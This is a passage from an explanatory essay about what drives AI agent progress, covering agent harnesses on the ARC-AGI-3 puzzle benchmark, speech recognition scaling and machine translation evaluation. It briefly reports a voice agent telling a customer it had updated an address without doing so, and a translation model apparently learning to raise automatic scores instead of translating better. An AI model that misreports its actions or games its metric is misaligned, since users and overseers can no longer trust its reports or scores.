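An agent's score also depends on which games it played. ARC Prize has published 25 games, with 183 levels. It tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its competition. Outside researchers can use only the public games, as *Schema* (2026) notes. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. A score on one set therefore can't be used in place of a score on the other.

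### What the first harness threw away

In the spring of 2026, even the best models scored below 1% on the semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games to find out why they did so poorly.

The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus had identified by its fourth move that a key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout and wasted moves testing that idea. Opus also won the first level of one game while misinterpreting what a click did, then made the same mistake in the second level and never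 recovered.

Although these look like defects in the models, OpenAI found a problem in ARC Prize's harness when it examined its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids, and some games run to hundreds of moves.

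OpenAI changed two settings, neither of which gives the model any information about the games. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, and compaction replaces older material with a summary when the history gets too long. In a booking, retained reasoning would preserve the agent's conclusion that greyed-out times are lunch breaks, and compaction would keep a shortened version of that conclusion after the original screenshots were removed.

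With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. The company has an interest in a higher score, but the explanation is plausible because it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning.

Chollet accepted most of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, if the tester reports them and the cost. The headline's comparison is unreliable because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private ones.

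### Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

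| Model | Games | Notes only | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | semi-private | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

One reading of this gap, given in the headline of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is that the software supplied something the model lacked. TNW's best evidence is a run with reasoning effort set to "none", in which Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far more than it scored with maximum reasoning and notes alone.

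The other reading is that the Standard harness discarded something Astra already had. An odd result from ARC Prize supports this. With notes alone, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. A likely explanation is that a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking becomes private, and the harness deletes it. Higher effort eventually makes up for the loss, but the model has to work things out again on every move.

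Retaining hidden reasoning can't explain the whole gain, because the score still rose by more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to retain. Better handling of the long history probably accounts for most of that increase. ARC Prize changed both features together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

The second reading seems closer to the truth for these two settings, because the adapter gave Astra no hints about the games and no way to run code. Taking away a person's notebook after every move would also lower their score, but nobody would say that the notebook had solved the puzzle. Still, a model can't keep its own history between requests, so other software has to do it. If that software is bad, the agent will perform badly however good the model is.

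The harness also affected the cost. Astra's best run with the adapter cost $18,817, and its best run without it cost $26,098. On games solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The cheaper run still cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### What the model contributed

Comparing Sol with Astra under the same harness shows how much the newer model added. With notes alone, the score on the semi-private games rose 55 points, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. TNW also considers this the fair comparison, and points out that many reports, including one of its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it.

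Nobody has reported a score for Sol with the adapter on the semi-private games. The two settings added 25 points on the public games. If they added the same on the semi-private ones, Sol would reach about 33%, roughly half of what Astra scored without them. On this rough estimate, better memory doesn't explain most of the difference between the two models.

The step from GPT-5.5 to Sol is harder to interpret because ARC Prize changed its standard prompt in June to invite models to carry notes forward. Because of the cost, it didn't retest the earlier models (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-5.5 might have done a little better with the new prompt.

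Astra's notes suggest what had improved. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record details such as an object's position, a control's effect or the order of the next few moves. ARC Prize describes these notes as symbolic world models, which combine ideas that LeCun and Marcus have advocated, although a language model wrote them. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this respect.

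Some of the improvement may be specific to games like these. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes another test of interactive puzzles, Witness, on which Opus 5 improved far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. One suggested reason is that companies train hardest for the best-known benchmark. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning, and that judging it would take detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra's result AGI, because its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

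### The 99.95% for Opus 5

A harness can do much more than preserve a model's history. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, reported that its software had raised Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The lower figure is the official semi-private result, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). But Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", which is the number of games in the public set. The 70-point rise therefore compares two different sets of games. (ARC Prize also lists 99.95% for the GPT-6 models, which is a separate result.)

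The design comes from *PRO-LONG* (2026). The harness writes every grid, action and outcome to a log file and never deletes anything. The model can't read the whole log at once, so it writes short programs to search it. It can also write a simulator of the game, check it against the log and use it to plan. The model then saves a list of moves, which the harness carries out and adds to the log.

In this case the software does supply something extra, since ARC Prize's human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, and its standard tests of models don't allow code either. The size of the effect is clearest for Sol, which has been run on the same public games with three harnesses. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. It reached 96.15% in a run labelled "cold" on Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, a scoreboard from a company that sells agent software.

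A public score can overstate how well a harness works, though. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Its technical report describes a less extreme case, in which a harness from Duke University researchers raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Nothing suggests that Strands or Agno replayed answers, but only a run on hidden games could show how well their designs work beyond the public ones.

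Adding parts doesn't reliably help either. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores on the public games, a system with six fixed agent roles scored 38.1% in May and cost $18,000. In July, a coding agent that wrote and tested a simulator of each game scored 99.0% for $400. ARC Prize's own adaptation of OpenClaw, which had memory and could run code, scored 5.2%. These systems may have used different models, so the leaderboard can't show which design is best, but it doesn't support the idea that adding specialized roles makes an agent better.

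### Do harness gains last?

Developers may spend months on a harness that the next model makes unnecessary. The ARC-AGI-3 technical report predicts that the best general ideas will move into the models. Its example is reasoning before answering. Researchers first got GPT-3 to do this with special prompts, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it.

Astra's result with notes alone fits the prediction. Astra received no more help with its memory than Sol did, and its own shorthand did part of what a better harness would otherwise have done. The best score reported with so little software rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September.

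But the adapter was still useful with a better model. It added 37 points to the best score of the strongest model ARC Prize had tested, and might have added more if scores weren't capped at 100%. Retained reasoning has also become an ordinary setting in OpenAI's service for developers, so they don't each have to build it, but it is still software outside the weights. Only part of the harness has therefore moved into the model, while the rest has moved into the product of the company that sells it.

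More recent scores can't show whether the gap has closed, because ARC Prize's *Results* doesn't name the harness for each. It lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November. If GPT-6.2 also scored close to 100% with notes alone, that would mean the adapter had been a temporary aid. New models still differ a great deal, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44% and the smaller Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

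For an agent that runs errands, a better model could probably replace some parts of the harness but not others. It may need fewer reminders of what it has already tried, and may write its own programs to search a log. It still won't have the user's appointments unless something looks them up. A spending limit also belongs in the harness, because it has to hold even when the model makes a mistake.

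## Speech recognition: what data and size achieved

If a dental practice takes bookings only by phone, an agent that can't recognize the receptionist's words can't book an appointment, however good its harness is. Researchers have measured speech recognition for decades, and that record is useful for checking the four positions.

If scale is enough, one general recipe should keep improving with more recordings and more parameters, and the gains should reach unusual accents and rare languages without special work. Sutton's argument about experience points to a weakness, because a recogniser trained on transcripts never finds out that a misspelt surname stopped a customer from logging in. People who want a different network would expect good designs to beat big ones, and Marcus would expect trouble with invented names and codes. If the surrounding software matters as much as the model, agents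 that use the same speech model should differ widely in how often they finish a job. (These are inferences from the four positions, not forecasts that anyone recorded.)

### From phonetic rules to 78 years of sound

The statistical recognisers that won the 1970s competition in Sutton's essay estimated probabilities from recordings instead of applying hand-written phonetic rules. Such a system picks the words W that maximise

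P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely people are to say them. "A table for two" and "a table for too" sound identical, so only the second factor can separate them. This approach changed the design, and it also needed more transcribed speech and more computing than a set of rules. Engineers still wrote a lot by hand, including pronunciation dictionaries.

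*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) replaced whole pipelines of such parts with neural networks. (Dario Amodei was then at Baidu, two years before he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis".) For each short slice of sound, such a network assigns a probability to every letter and to a blank. A program merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "n n – o o – t" becomes "not". Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark where each sound begins. The same method worked for English and Mandarin. The team trained seven times faster than with its previous system, and experiments that had taken weeks took days.

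OpenAI's Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), was trained on 680,000 hours (about 78 years) of audio from the internet, with transcripts that nobody had checked carefully. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits the variety of this data for Whisper's tolerance of noise, accents and different speaking styles. Without extra training, Whisper often did about as well on standard tests as systems tuned for them. But the design had changed from earlier systems too. Whisper is a transformer that takes in up to 30 seconds of sound and outputs text one token at a time, so its results don't show how much of its success came from the data and how much from the network.

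### Counting wrong words

The usual score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Suppose a user says "book me a checkup next week but not on Wednesday" and the transcript reads "book me a check up next week but on Wednesday". The transcript replaces "checkup" with "check", adds "up" and omits "not", which makes three errors in ten spoken words, or 30%. Splitting "checkup" is harmless but counts as two errors, while omitting "not" counts as one and would put the appointment on the wrong day.

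*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that a Microsoft system had matched people on this measure. The comparison used two sets of recorded phone calls. When strangers discussed an assigned topic, professional transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong and the system got 5.8% wrong. When friends and relatives talked freely, the figures were 11.3% and 11.0%.

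IBM's researchers disputed Microsoft's claim within months. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they reported that expert transcribers who were asked for high-quality work made fewer errors than Microsoft had found. The claim also covered only two sets of calls. Error rates for both people and the system were nearly twice as high on one set as on the other, so matching people on one kind of speech is weak evidence that a system would match them on another. Microsoft had also combined several neural networks for a benchmark that the field had been working on since the 1990s. It had no comparable evidence of how well the system would transcribe a four-year-old, speech on a noisy street or a caller with an unfamiliar accent.

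### Where the curves flatten

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, ran a much cleaner experiment on scale. They trained 13 Whisper-style models on public recordings in 150 languages, varying only the model size or the amount of data. For any one language, the word error rate followed a power law in model size, like the curves Hestness and colleagues had found.

The average error rate on six English tests fell from 12.1% with 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% with 9 billion. Going from 2 billion to 9 billion cut errors by only 11.3%, which implies an error rate of about 7.1% at 2 billion. Each doubling therefore removed about 16% of the errors up to 2 billion parameters, but only about 5% between 2 billion and 9 billion. An 18-billion model did no better than the 9-billion one on clear English audiobooks or on Mandarin, and slightly worse on Japanese, though it improved on Korean.

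More data also had diminishing returns, unless it came from a new source. Chen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 11,000 to 180,000 hours of speech from the same mixture. Accuracy in Korean, Polish and Dutch stopped improving well before 180,000 hours, and it fell in a few languages, probably because similar languages interfered with each other. Adding another 180,000 hours from a new, YouTube-based collection brought large gains in the languages that had stalled. The number of hours in a language explained only about half of the variation in error between languages. Spanish and Italian, where spelling follows sound closely, needed less data than English or French.

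Increasing model size helped most in languages with little training data. For the 50 languages with the least, each under 35 hours, the average error fell from 59% to 45% when the model grew from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. An agent that misheard nearly half the words could still hardly book an appointment.

Chen and colleagues also found that small models already identified the sounds of Japanese and Taiwanese Mandarin well, and that extra parameters mainly helped with choosing the right written characters. But when the team gave the models foreign speech labeled as English, the larger ones usually produced more convincing English sentences. Volunteers rated the coherence of the smallest model's sentences at 1.9 out of 5 and the 9-billion-parameter model's at 4.8. A fluent mistake is worse for an agent than gibberish, because gibberish gives it a reason to ask the caller to repeat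 something.

### The leaderboard in 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems on the same public recordings. By March 2026 the leaderboard had 86 systems. Cohere's Transcribe had the lowest average error on short English recordings, at 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large-v3.

Model size doesn't predict the ranking well. IBM's newer 1-billion-parameter model, with an error rate of 5.52%, beat its older 8-billion one, at 5.76%, and both beat Mistral's 24-billion model, at 6.62%. The best averages came from networks that use a Conformer, which combines a transformer that processes the whole recording with filters for short local patterns. This supports the view that design matters, but the companies also used different training data, so the ranking can't show how much the Conformer contributed. When NVIDIA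 extended one of its models from English to 25 languages, the model's English error rate rose slightly, from 6.05% to 6.32%. This is a mild case of the compromise that Liao and colleagues predict for a single learner.

Error rates have fallen since then. Cohere's second Transcribe model, released in December, averages 4.39%, against 6.26% for the first (Faisal, 2026, *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard*). Both have 2 billion parameters, and Faisal attributes the gain to a redesigned network. (The first version averaged 5.42% in March, so the leaderboard must have changed how it computes the average.) On a different set of tests, run by Artificial Analysis, the Chinese company StepFun reached 1.7% in September, down from 4.7% for its previous model (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot*).

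Such numbers may not justify another claim of human parity, because models may have learned patterns specific to the public tests, as Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird warn in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*. The leaderboard's maintainers share this concern. In Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), they announced 11 private test sets, with five accents and both scripted and spontaneous speech. They don't publish scores for individual sets, so that developers can't tune a model to one of them.

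An average error rate over all words also hides errors in the words an agent needs. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of whether transcripts preserve exact values such as email addresses, dates and account numbers. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet v3 both got about 10% of words wrong on the test recordings, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. Parakeet has the better average on the main leaderboard. If a booking depends on three such values and errors in them are independent, Whisper would get all three right about 67% of the time and Parakeet about 49%.

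### The speakers and words that still cause trouble

Young children's speech is among the hardest to transcribe. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes the largest collection of transcribed English child speech for building open models. Models trained on it make about half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. However, the new model for transcribing words still gets 31% of them wrong for children aged three and four, compared with 5% for those 12 and over.

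The same approach might work for impaired speech, but it is hard to tell from the standard scores, because the leaderboard's main English recordings come largely from meetings, audiobooks, talks and financial calls. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, study people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, and call for audits that involve the people affected. Without routine audits of this kind, nobody can tell whether these speakers benefit when the average error rate falls.

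For accents, noise and interruptions, there is a direct measure of what each costs an agent. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, had a simulated customer phone a shop, an airline or a telecoms company. The agent had to leave the company's database in the right state and tell the customer what they needed to know. On the 114 shop tasks, the researchers added one difficulty at a time to clear American speech:

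| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear American speech | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Noise lowered scores the least, which fits the idea that varied training data has largely solved the problem, although with 114 tasks a difference of four or five points could easily be due to chance. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only one, so the larger drop doesn't look like a limit of the technology. However, Ray and colleagues used synthetic voices and treat the accent results as indicative. The leaderboard has since added Egyptian and Nigerian English, which Bezzam (2026) announced in November in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*.

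Overlapping talk is a different problem, because a transcript records the words but usually not whom they were meant for. OpenAI's agent correctly ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people. Google's failed to respond to nearly a third of the customer's turns. A small amount of targeted training can help. In *Jarvis*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a speech model when to keep listening, when to answer and when to hand a request to a stronger model. They wrote 264 scenarios and trained an adapter with 0.07% as many parameters as the model. The trained model made the right choice at the right time in 162 of 164 new cases, although these also used synthetic speech.

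More data of the usual kind seems least likely to solve the problem of invented words. A recogniser can learn many surnames, but a new product code or a made-up email address may resemble nothing in its training data. A model good at guessing plausible words may then replace the unfamiliar word with a common one. Ray and colleagues told the agents to ask customers to spell aloud, which should help, but the agents still got names and email addresses wrong when customers spelled them letter by letter.

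### From hearing a request to completing it

GPT-5 succeeded on 85% of the 278 tasks in τ-Voice when it worked by text. The best voice agent succeeded on 51% with clear speech and 38% with noise, accents and interruptions.

Misheard speech explains only part of that gap. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it replies, scored 54% by text, barely above the best voice agent with clear speech. A text agent can take longer to reason because a caller soon notices a pause. Ray and colleagues also examined failed calls on tasks that text agents could do but most voice agents failed even with clear speech. Of 43 failures, 13 came from the agent's faulty logic and 10 from transcription errors. One agent told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having done anything. Transcription errors were especially damaging at the start of a call, because the agent couldn't do anything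 else until it had verified the customer's identity.

Developers have since made a lot of progress by having one model handle the conversation while another reasons in the background. In the standings Wang and colleagues reported in October, GPT Live 1 with GPT-6 Astra in the background succeeded on 81.7% of tasks, averaged over the three industries. GPT-Realtime 2, which works alone, scored 42.4%. These figures probably refer to the harder conditions, because the entry for an earlier OpenAI model matches the result Ray and colleagues got with all the difficulties added. The best voice result therefore came close to GPT-5's text score in about seven months. Text models have also improved, so voice may still be behind.

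Under this arrangement, a user may ask for Tuesday and then say "actually, make it Thursday" while the background model is still searching. Jarvis, the harness that Wang and colleagues built, handles this by giving each request a version number and discarding any result for a version the user has replaced. It also counts an answer as delivered only when the user has heard all of it.

With the same speech model and the same background model, Jarvis solved 192 of the 278 tasks, compared with 29 for an existing harness, Qwen Audio Agent. The comparison somewhat overstates Jarvis's advantage. Qwen Audio Agent solved none of the tasks that required a change to the database, and its totals in each industry were identical with two different speech models, so the 29 may mostly be tasks where leaving the database alone was correct. With two other speech models, Jarvis solved only 38 and 33 tasks.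 Its coordination helped one speech model much more than the others, so how well the software works depends on the model it coordinates.

### How much of the credit belongs to scale

Speech recognition strongly supports the general part of Sutton's lesson. Learned systems displaced hand-written phonetics, and broad, untidy data made them usable well beyond the laboratory. The evidence for increasing size alone is weaker. In English, models of about 2 billion parameters already had most of the benefit, and small models with newer designs now beat much larger ones. Larger models still help with rare languages, but recognition of children's speech improved through collecting the right recordings.

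The evidence would change if a plain Whisper-style model, trained on far more varied speech but with the same design, matched the newer networks on accents, children's speech and exact values. That result would suggest that the newer designs mainly compensate for missing data. If the model still lagged however varied its training data, the case for new designs would be much stronger.

A useful test for voice agents would run the same model and harness on the τ-Voice tasks by text, by voice, and by voice with a perfect transcript. If the transcript raised the voice score to the text score, it would be worth collecting much more data to improve speech recognition. If it barely helped, developers would do better to work on how the agent reasons and takes turns during a call.

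## Translation: from phrase tables to general language models

If a receptionist speaks German and the user doesn't, the user needs a translation of the phone call, even if the transcript is perfect. Translation is useful for separating the effects of data and design because researchers replaced the whole method more than once while the amount of text kept growing.

### Translating by counting phrases

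Statistical translation, the leading method of the 2000s, used the same kind of formula as the statistical speech recognisers. Given a German sentence g, the program looked for the English sentence e that maximised

P(g | e) × P(e)

The first factor came mostly from a phrase table, a long list of German phrases and their possible English equivalents, each with a probability. Programs built the table from documents people had translated, such as parliamentary records. The second factor measured how natural the English was. Programs could estimate it from ordinary English text alone, which is far easier to find than translations.

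The German word "Termin" can mean an appointment or a deadline. Suppose the phrase table gives 0.4 for "appointment" and 0.5 for "deadline", because it came from business documents. If "dentist's appointment" is a thousand times as likely as "dentist's deadline" in English text, multiplying the two probabilities gives "appointment" a score 800 times as high. More English text therefore improved translation from German, even when no German text was added.

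At Google, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) counted short sequences of words in up to 2 trillion tokens of text for *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, and found as many as 300 billion different sequences. The method that needed the least computation, "Stupid Backoff", scores a word by how often it has followed the previous few words. If the sequence never appeared in the text, the method drops the earliest word, tries again and multiplies the score by 0.4. Unlike probabilities, the scores don't add up to one. With more data, the quality of this crude method approached that of a much more careful one, as one would expect from Sutton's essay.

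But more text could hardly fix some mistakes. "Ich sage den Termin am Dienstag bei Dr. Weber ab" means "I'm cancelling Tuesday's appointment with Dr Weber". With "zu" instead of "ab" at the end, the speaker would be confirming it. "Sage" alone means "say". An ordinary phrase table can't store "sage … ab" as one phrase because seven words separate the two parts, though some later systems allowed gaps. No one could collect enough text to list every long phrase, either. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10^23 sequences of five words. Most are nonsense, but 2 trillion tokens contain only a tiny part of the rest.

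### What neural translation added

Neural translation replaced the tables with a single network that takes in the whole German sentence and outputs English one token at a time. Training lowers the same average error as pre-training, but with the German sentence as an additional input. Because the network represents words as lists of numbers, what it learns about "dentist" also helps with "orthodontist", whereas a table of counts treats the two words as unrelated.

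From 2014, researchers added attention, which lets the network draw on any word of the source at every step. Before it outputs the English verb, it gives each German word a score s and turns the scores into weights:

weight of word i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose "sage" and "ab" each score 2, "Termin" scores 0 and the other words score low enough to ignore. The weights are then 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The network mixes the three representations in those proportions, so the result combines mainly "sage" and "ab", however far apart they are.

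This design needed a lot of data. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained neural and phrase-based systems to translate from English to Spanish and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With 0.4 million words of training text, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. With 386 million words, the neural system led by 31.1 to 28.4, and by 31.1 to 30.4 when the phrase-based system also used a large language model. Hestness and colleagues had found that better network designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper. The change from phrase tables to networks did make it steeper, so the old method could not have caught up through more text alone.

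The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and tested on translation, then made it cheaper to use large amounts of data. Earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the words of a training sentence at once. This suits graphics processors, so the same budget pays for much more training. In translation, the new designs made scaling worthwhile.

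### The 2018 dispute over parity

In March 2018, a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan claimed that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers scored machine and human translations one sentence at a time, and the team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested the claim later that year. They showed professional translators pairs of translations, one from Microsoft's system and one by a person, and asked which kept the meaning better. When the translators judged single sentences, they chose the machine 50% of the time and the person 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. When they judged whole documents, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the person 52%. The remaining answers were ties. On fluency, they preferred the human version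 in both cases.

The unit of evaluation mattered because some errors are visible only across sentences. Chinese often leaves out the subject, so an English translator has to infer "he", "she" or "they" from what came before. A wrong pronoun can look fine until the reader sees the previous sentence. Similarly, a reader who sees only one sentence can't tell that an organisation's name has changed since the last paragraph. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it lacked the context to avoid such errors, and judging each sentence separately hid them.

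The definition of parity was also generous. It required only that a study find no significant difference between human and machine translations, and a small or noisy study is less likely to find one. Still, raters comparing whole documents chose the machine's version more than a third of the time, so the document result didn't show that machines were bad at translating news.

### General models against dedicated ones

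WMT, the field's main conference, now has people judge translations in the context of the document. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that the 2025 competition offered 30 language pairs and that people judged 16 of them. Raters marked each error as minor or major, then usually scored the passage from 0 to 100. The 60 systems included 20 language models and three commercial translation services that the organisers added for comparison.

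Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model not specially prepared for the competition, ranked in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Human translations ranked in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. The scores below are for translation from English. Shy-hunyuan-MT is a language model with 7 billion parameters that its developers trained specifically for translation.

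| Into | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Simplified Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 1.7 |

Different people rated each language, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The specialised model could beat Gemini in Chinese but was useless in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. Gemini probably scored low in Egyptian Arabic because systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead.

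The meaning of a "dedicated" translation system has also changed, as all but one of the outside teams used a language model somewhere in their system, mostly by further training an existing one. NLLB, a 2022 Meta model built only for translation, scored 24.1 in Icelandic. In the podcast *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie*, Kocmi pointed to academic models of around 9 billion parameters that had ranked close to far larger commercial ones.

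The human translations came from agencies and didn't go through the checks that a sworn or published translation would, so their poor scores don't show that machines had passed the best translators. The raters also disagreed a lot in some languages. For Chinese, the correlation between two raters' scores averaged only 0.23 on passages that every rater scored. In Serbian, a researcher found that raters had failed to flag made-up words and had marked correct passages as wrong, so the researcher re-annotated 40 documents. Gemini still beat the human translation on those documents, though the human version had slightly more passages of especially natural Serbian. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, a study from October 2026, also finds that machines now beat the human reference on accuracy, but that the ranking of systems changes with the scoring method.

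Automatic scores were less reliable than human judgments. They ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every judged language pair except the Bhojpuri one, while people usually ranked it lower. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this happened because its developers had used similar scoring programs as the reward in reinforcement learning. If so, the model had partly learned to raise its scores rather than translate better, which is the weakness in Silver and Sutton's idea of a learned reward.

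WMT (2026) listed 23 language pairs for 2026 and planned to have people compare systems directly. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that people marked 561,481 error spans, about half of them major, in the output of 48 systems. WMT also encouraged its human translators to start from machine output and correct it. An automatic scorer described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave these corrected versions an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every system, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The high rank may reflect careful revision, or just a bias in the scorer toward text that resembles machine output. The systems near the top included GPT-5.5, a general model, and Wayfinder, which combines several translations and checks the result, so the software around a model matters here too.

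### Languages with little text

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) nearly separates the effect of model size from that of data. Hy-MT2, the company's previous family of translation models, covered 38 languages. Hy-MT3 covers 102 in the same three sizes. The scores are for translation to and from Chinese, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Parameters | 33 widely used languages | 64 languages with less text |
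|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2 | 1.8 billion | 81 | 24 |
| Hy-MT2 | 7 billion | 87 | 38 |
| Hy-MT2 | 30 billion | 90 | 64 |
| Hy-MT3 | 1.8 billion | 86 | 73 |
| Hy-MT3 | 7 billion | 92 | 88 |
| Hy-MT3 | 30 billion | 94 | 92 |

Size helped most where text was scarce. Going from the smallest Hy-MT2 to the largest added 9 points in the widely used languages and 40 in the others. Adding those other languages to the training data for Hy-MT3 helped even more, and the smallest Hy-MT3 beat the largest Hy-MT2 on them. Tencent also made other changes between the two versions, but these probably account for only a small part of the gain, because the smallest model improved by just 5 points in the widely used languages, compared with 49 in the others.

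More computing at the time of use also partly substitutes for data. Letting Google's Gemma 4 31B reason before it answered raised its score on the 64 languages from 80 to 88. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes using the extra computing to generate several translations and have a model vote between pairs of them.

Two AI judges produced all of Tencent's scores, and one of them was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With reasoning on, that model came first overall in Tencent's ranking, but only fourth when OpenAI's GPT-OSS was the judge. The large gaps in the table are probably real, but a lead of two or three points may not be.

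Transfer from other languages is harder to measure. Hy-MT2's 64 points on languages outside its official list suggest that a large model can partly rely on its knowledge of related languages, or on small amounts of text in those languages that happened to be in its pre-training data. Gemini's success in Bhojpuri may come partly from its knowledge of Hindi. Transfer can also go wrong. At WMT in 2025, systems asked to translate into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, often produced Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. No system scored above 10 in Maasai, but the human translation scored 9.6 and the raters hardly agreed with each other, so we can't tell from that test how far behind the systems were.

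There may be too little text to add for the smallest languages. Tencent left Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi out of its tests on the 2026 WMT material. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes an entry for Northern Sámi built from dictionaries and hand-written rules, an approach that statistical translation was thought to have made obsolete.

### Translating while somebody is talking

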